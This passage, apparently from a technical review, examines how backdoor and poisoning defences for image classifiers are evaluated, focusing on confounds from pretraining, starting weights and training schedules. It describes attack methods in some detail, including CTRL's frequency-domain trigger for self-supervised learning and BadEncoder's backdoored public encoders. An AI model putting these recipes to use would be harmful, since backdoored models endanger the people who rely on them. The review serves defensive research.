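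Freezing the backbone lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points, and the full method recovers ten of them. The final stage unfreezes the backbone, drops the labels of half the images, switches to MixMatch and adds 190 epochs, all at the same time. No version unfreezes the SimCLR backbone and trains it with ordinary supervised learning on the trusted half, so the ten-point gain cannot be attributed to semi-supervised learning alone.

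DBD is also not consistently more accurate with SimCLR than with a supervised backbone. The supervised version is 1.3 points more accurate under both BadNets and Blended, but 0.8 points less accurate under the clean-label attack and 9.3 points less accurate under WaNet. Huang and colleagues do not explain the large drop under WaNet. Both versions start their final stage from a trained backbone, so this comparison can't show what either would gain over a random initialisation.

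### Changing the self-supervised method or the later stages

Huang and colleagues also replaced SimCLR with two other self-supervised methods. MoCo-V2 works much like SimCLR but keeps a queue of earlier representations to compare against. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, without pushing different photographs apart. Averaged over four attacks, DBD's clean accuracy was 91.8% with SimCLR, 92.1% with MoCo-V2 and 91.2% with BYOL. Attack success stayed below 2% in every case.

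So DBD does not depend on the details of SimCLR. But the swap can't show how much pretraining contributes, since every version includes it. It also can't separate the effect of training without labels from the effect of the heavy image distortions these methods use, and Huang and colleagues credit both.

Gao and colleagues trained networks on labelled images with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Clean accuracy averaged 95.4%, above the undefended 94.2%, but all five dirty-label attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The clean-label attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time. CutMix differs from SimCLR's cropping and recolouring, but the result makes it less likely that distortion alone explains DBD's protection.

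Gao and colleagues used ASD's splitting rule to cut DBD's third stage to 25 epochs, but they kept the SimCLR initialisation, so the experiment doesn't test whether pretraining is needed. They repeated the BadNets version with five random seeds and found the same speed-up under Blended, WaNet and the clean-label attack. Shortening the third stage also makes pretraining a larger share of the total computation. Based on the relative computation figures in the DBD paper, 100 epochs of SimCLR take about half of DBD's original computation and would take more than four-fifths of the shortened version's.

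### Protecting the early layers without separate pretraining

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, get clean early layers by another route. They start from random weights and train on all the labels, false ones included. But they attach a second output to the early layers and train it to reconstruct the input image, so the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

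with λ₁ = 10 by default. The idea is that the early layers must keep ordinary visual detail to reconstruct the image, which leaves the backdoor to form in the last few layers. The defender then throws away the last three layers and trains new ones on 2,500 clean images, with the early layers frozen.

The paper does report what happens without the reconstruction task. These results are for CIFAR-10 and the small network WRN16-1, with clean accuracy first.

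| Attack | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible perturbation | 85.1 / 100.0 | 83.7 / 0.7 |
| Trojan watermark | 84.3 / 51.9 | 80.0 / 12.0 |
| SIG (clean-label, faint brightness ramp) | 84.0 / 27.0 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 84.3 / 45.8 | 82.5 / 5.4 |

This ablation is better matched than DBD's. Both versions start from random weights and use the same clean images, schedule and number of epochs. They differ only in the extra loss, its output and the computation these require. Reconstruction also lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 4 points, so the protection cannot be a by-product of a generally better network. Under the invisible attack, raising λ₁ from 0 to 1 to 10 reduced attack success from 100% to 54% to 0.7%, as expected if the reconstruction task itself is responsible.

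Wang, Hong and colleagues also ran the full defence on unpoisoned data, where it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for normal training. The defence lowered accuracy by 5.9 points even with no backdoor to remove, which is close to the average loss under attack.

In their test of where to divide the network, the Blended attack still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced only the final layer and retrained it on clean images alone. In DBD's ablation, the same kind of attack succeeded only 12% of the time, even though the final layer was trained on poisoned data. The networks and poisoning rates differ, but the contrast supports Huang and colleagues' argument that a backbone trained partly on false labels learns the backdoor, and that an auxiliary task does not fully prevent this.

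### Three control runs that are missing

None of these papers reports training the whole network from DBD's self-supervised weights on the poisoned labels with no defence. That run would supply *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁). If attack success returned to nearly 100%, DBD's later stages would be essential for keeping the backdoor out once the backbone is trainable again. If it stayed low, pretraining would provide most of the defence, and the sorting and MixMatch would mainly help accuracy.

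The closest substitutes keep the backbone frozen. One is DBD's own version with a plain last layer. Others come from *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025), which presents a defence called VIBE. VIBE treats each image's correct label as unknown and alternates between guessing these labels and training on the guesses. In one experiment, several methods use the same frozen features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on other images. Logistic regression on those features is an undefended last layer. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

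| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, ResNet-18 | 94.8 / 91.7 | 72.7 / 98.7 |
| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features | 98.1 / 6.7 | 60.6 / 57.7 |
| DBD on DINOv2 features | 99.3 / 3.0 | 90.7 / 3.8 |
| VIBE on DINOv2 features | 99.3 / 0.1 | 92.3 / 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the ordinary ResNet-18 with logistic regression on frozen DINOv2 features lowers attack success by 85 points before any defence acts. Comparing VIBE on DINOv2 directly with the ResNet-18 would therefore credit VIBE with nearly 92 points, when its own contribution is under 7. On CIFAR-100 VIBE contributes much more, about 58 of the 99 points. However, the logistic regression there looks suspiciously weak. VIBE reaches 92% accuracy on the same features, and it is hard to see why 10% poisoned data should lower a linear classifier's accuracy by more than 30 points. A better-fitted baseline might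 change VIBE's share of the 99 points. The 85-point drop on CIFAR-10 also combines the effects of pretraining, network size and freezing, because the ResNet-18 is far smaller and all its layers are trained.

The second missing run would train rival training-time defences from DBD's starting weights. They might not all benefit. ABL, for instance, finds poisoned images by how quickly the network fits them, and a pretrained network may fit clean images quickly too.

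The main CIFAR-10 results of Sabolić and colleagues do not fill this gap. In them, VIBE starts from All4One, a self-supervised method, and averages 94.3% clean accuracy and 3.2% attack success, against 91.4% and 17.7% for DBD. But DBD's figures for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the clean-label attack match those in the original DBD paper to the printed decimal, and ABL's match those of Gao and colleagues. The earlier papers poisoned 5% of the data in the dirty-label attacks, whereas VIBE's default is 10%. Sabolić and colleagues probably copied these baselines, in which case the defences shared neither a starting point nor a poisoned dataset. A smaller test is better controlled because it builds both VIBE and DBD on SimCLR. VIBE does better in that test, which uses an attack designed to corrupt self-supervised learning. This is evidence for VIBE's later steps, but only against a defence already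 built around pretraining.

The third missing run is DBD from random weights, with the time saved on SimCLR given to the later stages. DBD's version with a supervised backbone cannot replace this run, because that backbone has already learned the trigger. ASD shows that a related method can work from a random start, but it uses 100 clean images as a guide. For VIBE, Sabolić and colleagues do plot training with and without self-supervised pretraining, and report that pretraining makes VIBE converge faster and generalise better. However, the faster convergence applies only to the stage after pretraining. On CIFAR-100, pretraining takes 8.5 hours and VIBE itself takes 0.9, so a fair run from random weights would train for roughly ten times as long as VIBE's own 0.9 hours.

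On an unpoisoned 30-class subset of ImageNet, VIBE reached a clean accuracy of 96.7% or 96.9%, depending on the variant, compared with 95.9% for the undefended network. Because there was no poison to remove, this small gain must come from the initialisation, the training recipe or chance.

### Is pretraining part of the defence?

A natural objection is that these control runs are the wrong test, because pretraining is part of the defence. Huang and colleagues see learning features without labels as the remedy, so removing SimCLR from DBD removes the protective step. Sabolić and colleagues include such pretraining in VIBE for a related reason. A method that trains on its own guesses can settle on a bad solution, and the solution it reaches depends strongly on its starting point.

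The reply is largely right about attack success. DBD's ablation shows that the defence fails without label-free features, so a comparison that removed them would be testing a different method. Subtracting pretraining's whole effect on attack success and calling the remainder DBD's "true" effect would be equally wrong.

The reply is much weaker for clean accuracy. Nobody claims that pretraining's general gain in accuracy is protection against backdoors, and any network could have it. The reply is also much weaker for a user who plans to start from downloaded weights such as DINOv2 whichever defence they use, because that user already has the pretrained start and needs to know what the remaining steps add.

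A defence can also use pretraining only to filter the data. *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) models each class in a self-supervised feature space, uses these models to find poisoned images, and then trains on the cleaned dataset. If that final training starts from random weights, the classifier is protected without inheriting the pretrained features, and its clean accuracy can be compared directly with that of an undefended network trained the same way.

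## Experiments that change the starting weights

An ablation changes the starting weights of a network that already has a defence. The complementary experiment omits the defence and trains the same network on the same poisoned data, starting from random, supervised pretrained or self-supervised pretrained weights. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but most also changed something besides the starting weights.

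### Transfer learning and training from scratch

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of poisoning attacks because earlier researchers had tested them in settings too different to compare. The benchmark has two training modes. In transfer learning, a network trains on clean CIFAR-100 images for 400 epochs. The user then freezes it and trains only a new last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned. In training from scratch, the network starts from random weights and trains for 200 epochs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which 500 are poisoned.

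The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack are backdoors. The other three attacks use no trigger and try to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The table gives each attack's success rate over 100 trials.

| Attack | Transfer, attacker has the pretrained network | Transfer, attacker has a different network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
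| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope (no trigger) | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |

Every attack did better in transfer learning. The reason is fairly clear for the triggerless attacks, in which the attacker arranges the poisoned images around the target image in the feature space of a known network. Freezing that network preserves the arrangement. Most of the advantage disappears when the user has a different network.

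The results for the two backdoors are too weak to interpret. The standard errors are as large as 5 points, and a more detailed table in the same paper lists 3% and 2% where this one has 5% and 10%. The two modes also differ in the number of images, the number of poisoned images and the number of layers that can change, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

In a second experiment, attacks succeeded far less often against pretrained networks, but other changes to the setup reduced their success at least as much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original test of the clean-label backdoor, which trains a small network from scratch, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. With networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, it succeeded 2% of the time. One would expect such a drop if good features protect against clean-label attacks, but the pretrained networks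 had also trained with random crops and flips. When the team added ordinary data normalisation and augmentation to the original test, success fell to 1% without any pretraining. The hidden-trigger attack's success fell from 69% to 25% with the CIFAR-100 networks, but replacing the original AlexNet with a ResNet-18 was enough to lower it to 18%.

The paper is more informative about clean accuracy. The team trained three kinds of network on the same 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, once from random weights and once with the frozen CIFAR-100 features. Pretraining raised accuracy from 59.7% to 80.4% for a ResNet-18, from 60.7% to 75.0% for a VGG11, and from 68.6% to 79.5% for a MobileNetV2. No defence was used, so these gains of 11 to 21 points come from the pretrained features and the extra training that produced them. On a dataset this small, pretraining could hide a ten-point loss of accuracy caused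 by a defence.

The ResNet-18 reached 95.0% accuracy when trained from random weights on all 50,000 images, so pretraining could add at most five points. This fits DBD's results, which showed gains over the undefended network only on the ImageNet subset, which has fewer images per class.

### Shortcuts that a pretrained network can ignore

Better-controlled evidence about starting weights comes from research on a related problem, unlearnable examples. These are images that their owner has altered to prevent anyone from training a useful classifier on them. The owner adds a faint pattern to each image that predicts its label. A network trained on these images learns the pattern and neglects the content, so it fails on ordinary test images, which don't have the pattern.

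Like backdoors, these give the network a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label more easily than the content does. They are not backdoors, though, because they alter the whole dataset instead of a few per cent of it, have no target class, and reduce clean accuracy.

Earlier studies had suggested that pretraining makes networks less likely to rely on spurious cues. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether unlearnable examples still work on a pretrained network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on altered CIFAR-10 images, some from random weights and some from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with every layer trainable. The figures are accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over five seeds for each method. Chance is 10%, and low accuracy means the alteration worked.

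| Method of altering the images | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 |
| Linearly separable perturbations | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.3 | 23.2 |
| 14A, a universal generator | 41.3 | 65.7 |
| BAIT, designed for pretrained networks | 10.2 | 14.4 |

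Starting from ImageNet weights gives 84.1% on unaltered images, so in the second row pretraining cancels the effect of the alteration almost completely. The training recipes may not match exactly. The pretrained networks trained at a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for a network that starts from random weights. (The 84.1% is well below the 95% that Schwarzschild's team got from random weights with a longer, more standard recipe.) The starting weights are the more likely cause, because in a further experiment accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily as pretrained layers were replaced with random ones, a few at a time.

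Training on the altered images barely moved randomly initialised weights, presumably because the network learned almost at once to predict the labels from the pattern, which left little loss to reduce. Pretrained weights moved about as far as they did on unaltered data, and test accuracy rose along with training accuracy.

The effect of pretraining also depends on the dataset used for it. On CIFAR-10 images altered by the transferable method, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 82.3%. One pretrained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, reached 49.0%, because features for recognising digits help less in recognising objects such as ships.

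The unlearnable-example results support the idea that pretraining weakens clean-label backdoor attacks, but they give no reason to expect protection against dirty-label attacks such as BadNets. Unlearnable images have correct labels, so a network with good features can predict the labels from the image content and ignore the added pattern without increasing its training loss. The same is true of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack. In a dirty-label attack, however, only the trigger predicts the false labels.

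A pretrained network may appear to resist an attack only because the attacker designed the attack for random starting weights. BAIT instead computes the alterations on an ImageNet-pretrained network, alternating between two steps. The first trains the network on altered images with their true labels. The second adjusts the pattern for class *j* until it makes the network classify images of other classes as *j*. The resulting pattern overrides the content of an image, much as a backdoor trigger does, and it pushed the pretrained network back down to 14.4%.

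Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied where in a network a shortcut forms. One of their shortcuts looks rather like the running example. They blend a handwritten digit into the top-left corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, and in most of the images (15 in 16, or 127 in 128) it matches the class. They compare a network trained on these images with one trained on images whose digits are random, and then exchange parts between the two. Let *f* be the layers that extract features and *g* the classifier on top, with subscript 1 for training on matching digits and 0 for random digits. Let *g*₁′ be a classifier trained on matching digits on top of *f*₀. The rise in test error then splits in two:

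$$\mathrm{er}(g_1, f_1) - \mathrm{er}(g_0, f_0) = [\mathrm{er}(g_1, f_1) - \mathrm{er}(g_1', f_0)] + [\mathrm{er}(g_1', f_0) - \mathrm{er}(g_0, f_0)]$$

The first bracket measures how much the feature layers have come to encode the digit, and the second measures how much the classifier ignores the content even when its features are clean. Tsoy and Konstantinov make the same kind of split at every depth of the network, and they train the exchanged parts side by side so that each can gradually adapt to the other.

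In networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, no single block of layers accounted for the damage. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers contributed mostly by losing features that were useful on clean images. Starting from pretrained weights therefore does not confine a shortcut to the last layers if all the layers can train. This does not establish whether shortcuts are weaker than in networks trained from scratch. The location of the encoding also varied a great deal, and dataset and architecture explained 87% of that variance, so a result about one network may not hold for another.

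### Whether self-supervised features are free of backdoors

In DBD's ablation, a plain last layer on frozen SimCLR features held the attack success rate to 5% for BadNets and 12% for Blended. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, got much higher rates from a similar set-up. They took an encoder (a pretrained network that turns images into features) trained without labels on STL-10, a dataset of photographs much like CIFAR-10, and trained a classifier on top of it with poisoned CIFAR-10 data and no defence. BadNets succeeded 92.2% of the time and Blended 89.1%, with clean accuracy at 85%. More poison does not explain the difference, because stamped images made up 20% of the target class, which is about 1,250 images judging by the paper's detection rates, or half the number in DBD's tests.

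Several differences could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues train the last few layers of the network rather than a single one, which gives the classifier more capacity to detect a faint trace of the trigger. This is a more likely reason than the choice of pretraining images. DBD's backbone had trained on the stamped images themselves, and may have learned to treat a photograph with the square and one without it as equivalent, which an encoder trained on STL-10 would not have learned. But DINOv2 features also come from other images, and logistic regression on them still resisted most attacks on CIFAR-10. The triggers used by Zhang and colleagues may also have been easier to see. Whatever the reason, self-supervised features alone do not stop a dirty-label attack. The low figures in DBD's ablation probably depend on the small classifier as well as on the features.

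In these experiments the attack enters through the labelled data, but an attacker can also target the self-supervised stage. Huang and colleagues excluded such attacks, saying they require control of the training process. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning the data is enough. Its attack, CTRL, adds a trigger to 1% of the training images, all from the target class, and changes nothing else.

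CTRL exploits the way self-supervised training pulls together the features of two distorted copies of one photograph. Suppose the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the features of the clean image *x* and those of the trigger *r*:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

Marking the second copy with a plus sign, the similarity between the two copies is

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

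Training increases the sum, whose last term grows when the trigger's features resemble those of the photograph. If the target class is cats, every triggered photograph shows a cat, so the trigger's features move towards those of cats. A classifier trained later on clean labels will tend to label anything with the trigger as a cat. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered photographs come from many classes, so the same term moves the trigger's features in many directions and doesn't tie them to any one class.

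The attack works only if the trigger is present in both copies after the distortions. Random cropping usually cuts off a small square in a corner, so Li, Pang and colleagues put the trigger in the frequencies of the image instead. They separate brightness from colour, apply a discrete cosine transform to the two colour channels, strengthen a couple of chosen frequencies and transform back. This leaves a faint ripple across the whole photograph. Any crop contains some of it, a mirror image still has it, and people rarely notice small changes in colour. Converting a copy to greyscale should remove most of the ripple, but self-supervised training converts only some of the copies.

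The comparison with square patches supports this explanation. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Chance is about 10% here, because the test images include the target class. SimSiam is a self-supervised method similar to BYOL.

| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch in a fixed corner | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Square patch at a random position | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
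| CTRL's ripple | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |

Self-supervised training seems to purify the features when the trigger is a corner patch, as it is in many tests of DBD, but not when it is the ripple. Clean accuracy was between 79% and 83% in all nine cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference.

The paper's headline figure of 99% depends on using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. SimCLR's attack success was 36% when the test trigger was as faint as the training trigger, and 99% when it was five times as strong. A separate experiment in the paper gives 67% for the faint trigger, so these numbers are not very stable. The table uses a test trigger twice as strong as the training trigger.

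Further training on clean labelled data helps only a little. Attack success fell from 86.3% to 71.7% when the whole network was fine-tuned rather than just the classifier. DBD's sorting step probably wouldn't help, because CTRL's images have correct labels. Detectors may also do worse on self-supervised networks. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in the features, caught 63% of ripple-triggered inputs when the backdoor came from supervised training and 28% when it came from CTRL.

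### Attack strength and the length of pretraining

Two papers on cleaning poisoned data also record how a backdoor develops during self-supervised pretraining. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, which pretrains a network on the poisoned images, groups the images by their features, and looks for any small patch that, when pasted onto other images, moves them into the group of the image it came from. The defender removes the images containing such a patch and pretrains again. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) follows the same plan but locates the patch by covering parts of each image and checking whether the image's group changes.

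Both teams poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images, by pasting a patch on half the images of one target class. They saved the network every 20 epochs and used a small clean labelled set to train a classifier on each saved version. They then counted how many of 4,950 test images from other classes, all carrying the patch, the classifier assigned to the target class. The table gives these counts as attack success rates. The first two columns come from Tejankar's team, who used a ResNet-18 with BYOL. The last two come from Qian's team, who used a ViT-B (a transformer, larger than the ResNet-18) with MoCo-v3.

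| Epoch | Rottweiler | Ambulance | Laptop | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 63.5 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 80 | 36.1 | 5.3 | 47.8 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 54.3 | 21.0 | 45.2 | 24.7 |
| 140 | 33.8 | 18.4 | 47.0 | 30.0 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 18.1 | 52.4 | 35.5 |

In all four cases the attack is weak at epoch 40 and far stronger by epoch 100. Clean accuracy also rises, from about 25% at epoch 20 to between 61% and 64% at epoch 100, so the network learns the trigger while it is learning useful features. After epoch 100, clean accuracy gains about another 5 points, while attack success drifts or changes sharply. Attack success for the rottweiler also fell by 27 points between epochs 60 and 80.

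A network that stopped pretraining at epoch 40 would look almost immune to this attack without any defence. If one defence uses short pretraining and another uses long pretraining, part of the difference in their attack success may come from the pretraining length. It would be wrong to rely on the exact numbers, however, because each column follows a single pretraining run, and a checkpoint from epoch 60 of a 200-epoch run differs from a network whose schedule was meant to end at 60. The epochs also don't translate directly to DBD's pretraining on CIFAR-10.

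The choice of self-supervised method matters about as much as the length. With the same ResNet-18 architecture and poisoning rate, Tejankar and colleagues found an average attack success of 14.2% after MoCo-v2 and 42.0% after BYOL. The MoCo-v2 network was also less accurate (50.0% compared with 66.5%), which again suggests that networks with weak features learn the trigger less well. Masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, seem more resistant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, MAE networks misclassified an average of 2% of triggered images as the target class, compared with 14% for MoCo-v3, though the two averages cover different sets of target classes. Fine-tuning itself also matters, since the same MoCo-v3 networks misclassified 34.5% of triggered images as the target when only the last layer was trainable.

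A stronger backdoor can help a defence such as PatchSearch, which finds poisoned images by their effect on the network and so needs a network that has learned the trigger. Of the 20 images PatchSearch ranked as most suspicious, 99.5% were poisoned when the network came from BYOL and 52.5% when it came from MoCo-v2. Tejankar's team therefore used a different, more easily backdoored network to clean the data for MoCo-v2. Testing PatchSearch after a short pretraining run could make both the attack and the defence look ineffective.

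Qian and colleagues gave PatchSearch and their own defence the same backdoored network to search with, so the difference between the two comes from which images they removed and from the final training run. Average clean accuracy was 69.3% with no defence, 66.9% after PatchSearch and 69.7% after their own method. Average attack success was 38.8%, 4.8% and 0.7%, respectively. PatchSearch deleted about 12,800 images, most of them clean. In the original PatchSearch paper, with the same architecture, pretraining method and poisoning rate, it deleted only about 1,570. Sharing the starting weights made the comparison fairer, but it could not guarantee that PatchSearch worked as it had in the original paper.

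### Encoders that arrive with a backdoor

Many users download a pretrained encoder instead of training their own. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) showed in *BadEncoder* that an attacker can put a backdoor into such an encoder and publish it. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and at least one picture of the target class, such as a stop sign. The attacker then adjusts the weights so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same features as the stop sign, while the stop sign and all ordinary images keep their original features.

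A classifier trained on this encoder will label triggered images as stop signs, even if the user's training data is clean. The attacker needs no access to the user's data or training. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for German road signs, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Across the experiments, the loss of accuracy on clean images was mostly within 1%. The attack also worked on two public encoders, one that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences in the DBD comparison, failed to detect the backdoors in the resulting classifiers.

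Zhang's team consider a user who may face a poisoned encoder, a poisoned dataset or both, and who can train only part of the network. They argue that defences designed for training from scratch do badly here, and some of their results show why this happens even with a clean encoder. Activation clustering, for example, looks for poisoned images that form a separate cluster in feature space. When only the classifier trains, the encoder's features do not adapt to the false labels, so the poisoned images stay mixed in with the clean ones. The method caught 72% of the poisoned images under BadNets and none under Blended. After the user removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks still succeeded 76% and 82% of the time, respectively.

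Starting every defence from the same pretrained weights can therefore favour some over others. Activation clustering loses the separation it depends on, while a method such as VIBE loses nothing because it already starts from self-supervised features. Testing every defence on one encoder shows which works best with that encoder, but not how each would perform with the starting weights it was designed for.

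A shared encoder also has to be clean, and users have few ways to check this. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, offer a check that needs neither labels nor access to the encoder's training. Independently trained encoders tend to agree about which images resemble each other, so a small model learns this pattern of agreement from clean images and flags inputs on which the suspect encoder departs from the others. But the method assumes that the other encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, are clean, so it improves on trusting a single encoder only if the same attacker has not compromised them too. A copy of CLIP from an unknown uploader would not be a safe reference, since Jia's team put a backdoor into CLIP.

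If the shared encoder has a backdoor, the usual measurements can miss it, because attack success rates measure only the trigger that the tester put into the dataset. A defence that freezes the encoder could reduce that rate to nearly zero and still keep the encoder's own backdoor. A defence that trains from random weights would leave neither backdoor in the model, but might still rank lower because of its lower clean accuracy.

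## Experiments that change the training length or schedule

Training length alone can determine whether a backdoor survives. BadEncoder's backdoored encoders keep their backdoor when the user trains only a classifier on top of them. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) trained the whole network instead, and a single epoch cut attack success from 99.8% to 12.7%. This training was meant only to adapt the encoder to a new task, not to remove a backdoor.

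### Extra training as a defence

Sha and colleagues also tested transfer learning from a backdoored classifier. They replaced its last layer and trained the whole network on clean CIFAR-10 images. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate of the BadNets attack had fallen from 94.5% to 22.1%. With a different learning-rate schedule, it fell to 9.6% in three epochs, and clean accuracy was 93.6%. This schedule repeatedly raises the learning rate from a low base to a high maximum and drops it back, with a lower maximum after about ten epochs. The large steps are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the small steps to preserve its accuracy. The three-epoch run used about 33 times fewer epochs than ordinary fine-tuning, but only about seven times less GPU time (0.089 hours against 0.617).

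Ordinary fine-tuning is less reliable at removing a backdoor when the model already does the user's task. The backdoor can then survive even if the user has a clean copy of the whole training set. A low attack success rate also does not mean that the weights have returned to a never-poisoned state. In one of these tests, an attacker could put the BadNets backdoor back into a fine-tuned network in two epochs, but needed seven to put it into a clean network.

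Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on the learning rate and the amount of clean data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 networks with a BadNets backdoor for 10 epochs on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate was 5% or less after fine-tuning. A learning rate of 0.01 removed none of the 14 backdoors, 0.02 removed one, and 0.05 removed all of them. Using more clean data also helped, partly because ten epochs over a larger set contain more gradient steps. In ten networks fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.02, no backdoors were removed with 1% of the data, six were removed with 20%, and all ten were removed with 100%.

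A defence that includes fine-tuning therefore needs a control: plain fine-tuning with the same clean images, number of steps and learning rates, but without the defence's special step. BackdoorBench comes close to this for NAD, which is fine-tuning guided by a teacher network. Against BadNets, Xu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.5% and NAD left 1.4%. NAD lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and plain fine-tuning lost 1.0, so the guidance added a cost and no visible protection. Against Blended the two left 87.5% and 67.6%, so there the guidance did help, though not nearly enough. (NAD also has to train the teacher, so the lengths do not match exactly.)

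The victim's own training matters as well. With identical settings, fine-tuning reduced BadNets' attack success to 1.5% on BackdoorBench's victims but only to 36.9% on victims that Xu's team had trained with their own code. BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.01, while the team had used 40 epochs at 0.1. When they retrained three victims with BackdoorBench's recipe, fine-tuning reduced attack success to 2.0%. With 40 epochs at 0.01, it fell only to 13.2%, so the learning rate alone does not explain the difference. The longer recipe also produced a slightly weaker backdoor before fine-tuning (90% attack success against about 95%), which may partly explain the lower figure afterwards.

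### Victims whose learning rate never falls

BackdoorBench trains most of its victims for 100 epochs on a cosine learning-rate schedule. It uses different settings for three of its sixteen attacks: WaNet, BPP (which reduces the number of colours in an image) and Input-Aware (which generates a separate trigger for each image). The schedule for these three lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training stops at epoch 100, so their learning rate is never reduced.

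Xu and colleagues traced these numbers to the original code for the attacks, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, most of them at reduced learning rates. BackdoorBench shortened the runs but kept the reductions at the same epochs. The benchmark's 2022 paper lists this schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware. The schedule leaves the victim models on CIFAR-10 two to three points less accurate than they would be after annealing, and many post-training defences then supply some of the training that the models missed.

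### The clean twin and the tare

To separate this effect from the damage done by removing a backdoor, Xu's team trained a clean twin for each victim, using the same recipe, schedule and seed. BackdoorBench requires at least one poisoned image, so the twins have ten among 50,000. A twin counts as clean only if the trigger works on it less than 5% of the time. With ten poisoned images, the Blended attack succeeded about 13% of the time, so those twins have only one. As a later check, the team bypassed the restriction and trained twins with no poison, which changed the results below by at most 0.35 points.

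The victim and the twin then go through the same defence. Let *V* and *T* be their clean accuracies before it, and *V*ᴅ and *T*ᴅ their accuracies after it. The tare is what the twin loses, named after the weight of an empty container. The reported cost splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{V - V_D}_{\text{reported cost}} = \underbrace{(T - T_D)}_{\text{tare}} + \underbrace{[(V - V_D) - (T - T_D)]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

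The interaction is the extra accuracy that the network loses to the defence because it was poisoned. If a paper measures accuracy loss from a baseline other than the victim, the gap between that baseline and the victim adds a third term, the baseline drift. This term is zero in all the results here.

The table shows the split for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, averaged over eleven seeds. The Neural Cleanse average covers only eight seeds because the method failed to remove the backdoor in the other three. SAU and I-BAU search for small changes to images that cause wrong predictions and train the network to resist them. Fine-pruning switches off rarely active parts of the network and then fine-tunes it.

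| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | +0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | +1.77 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | +4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | +0.22 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

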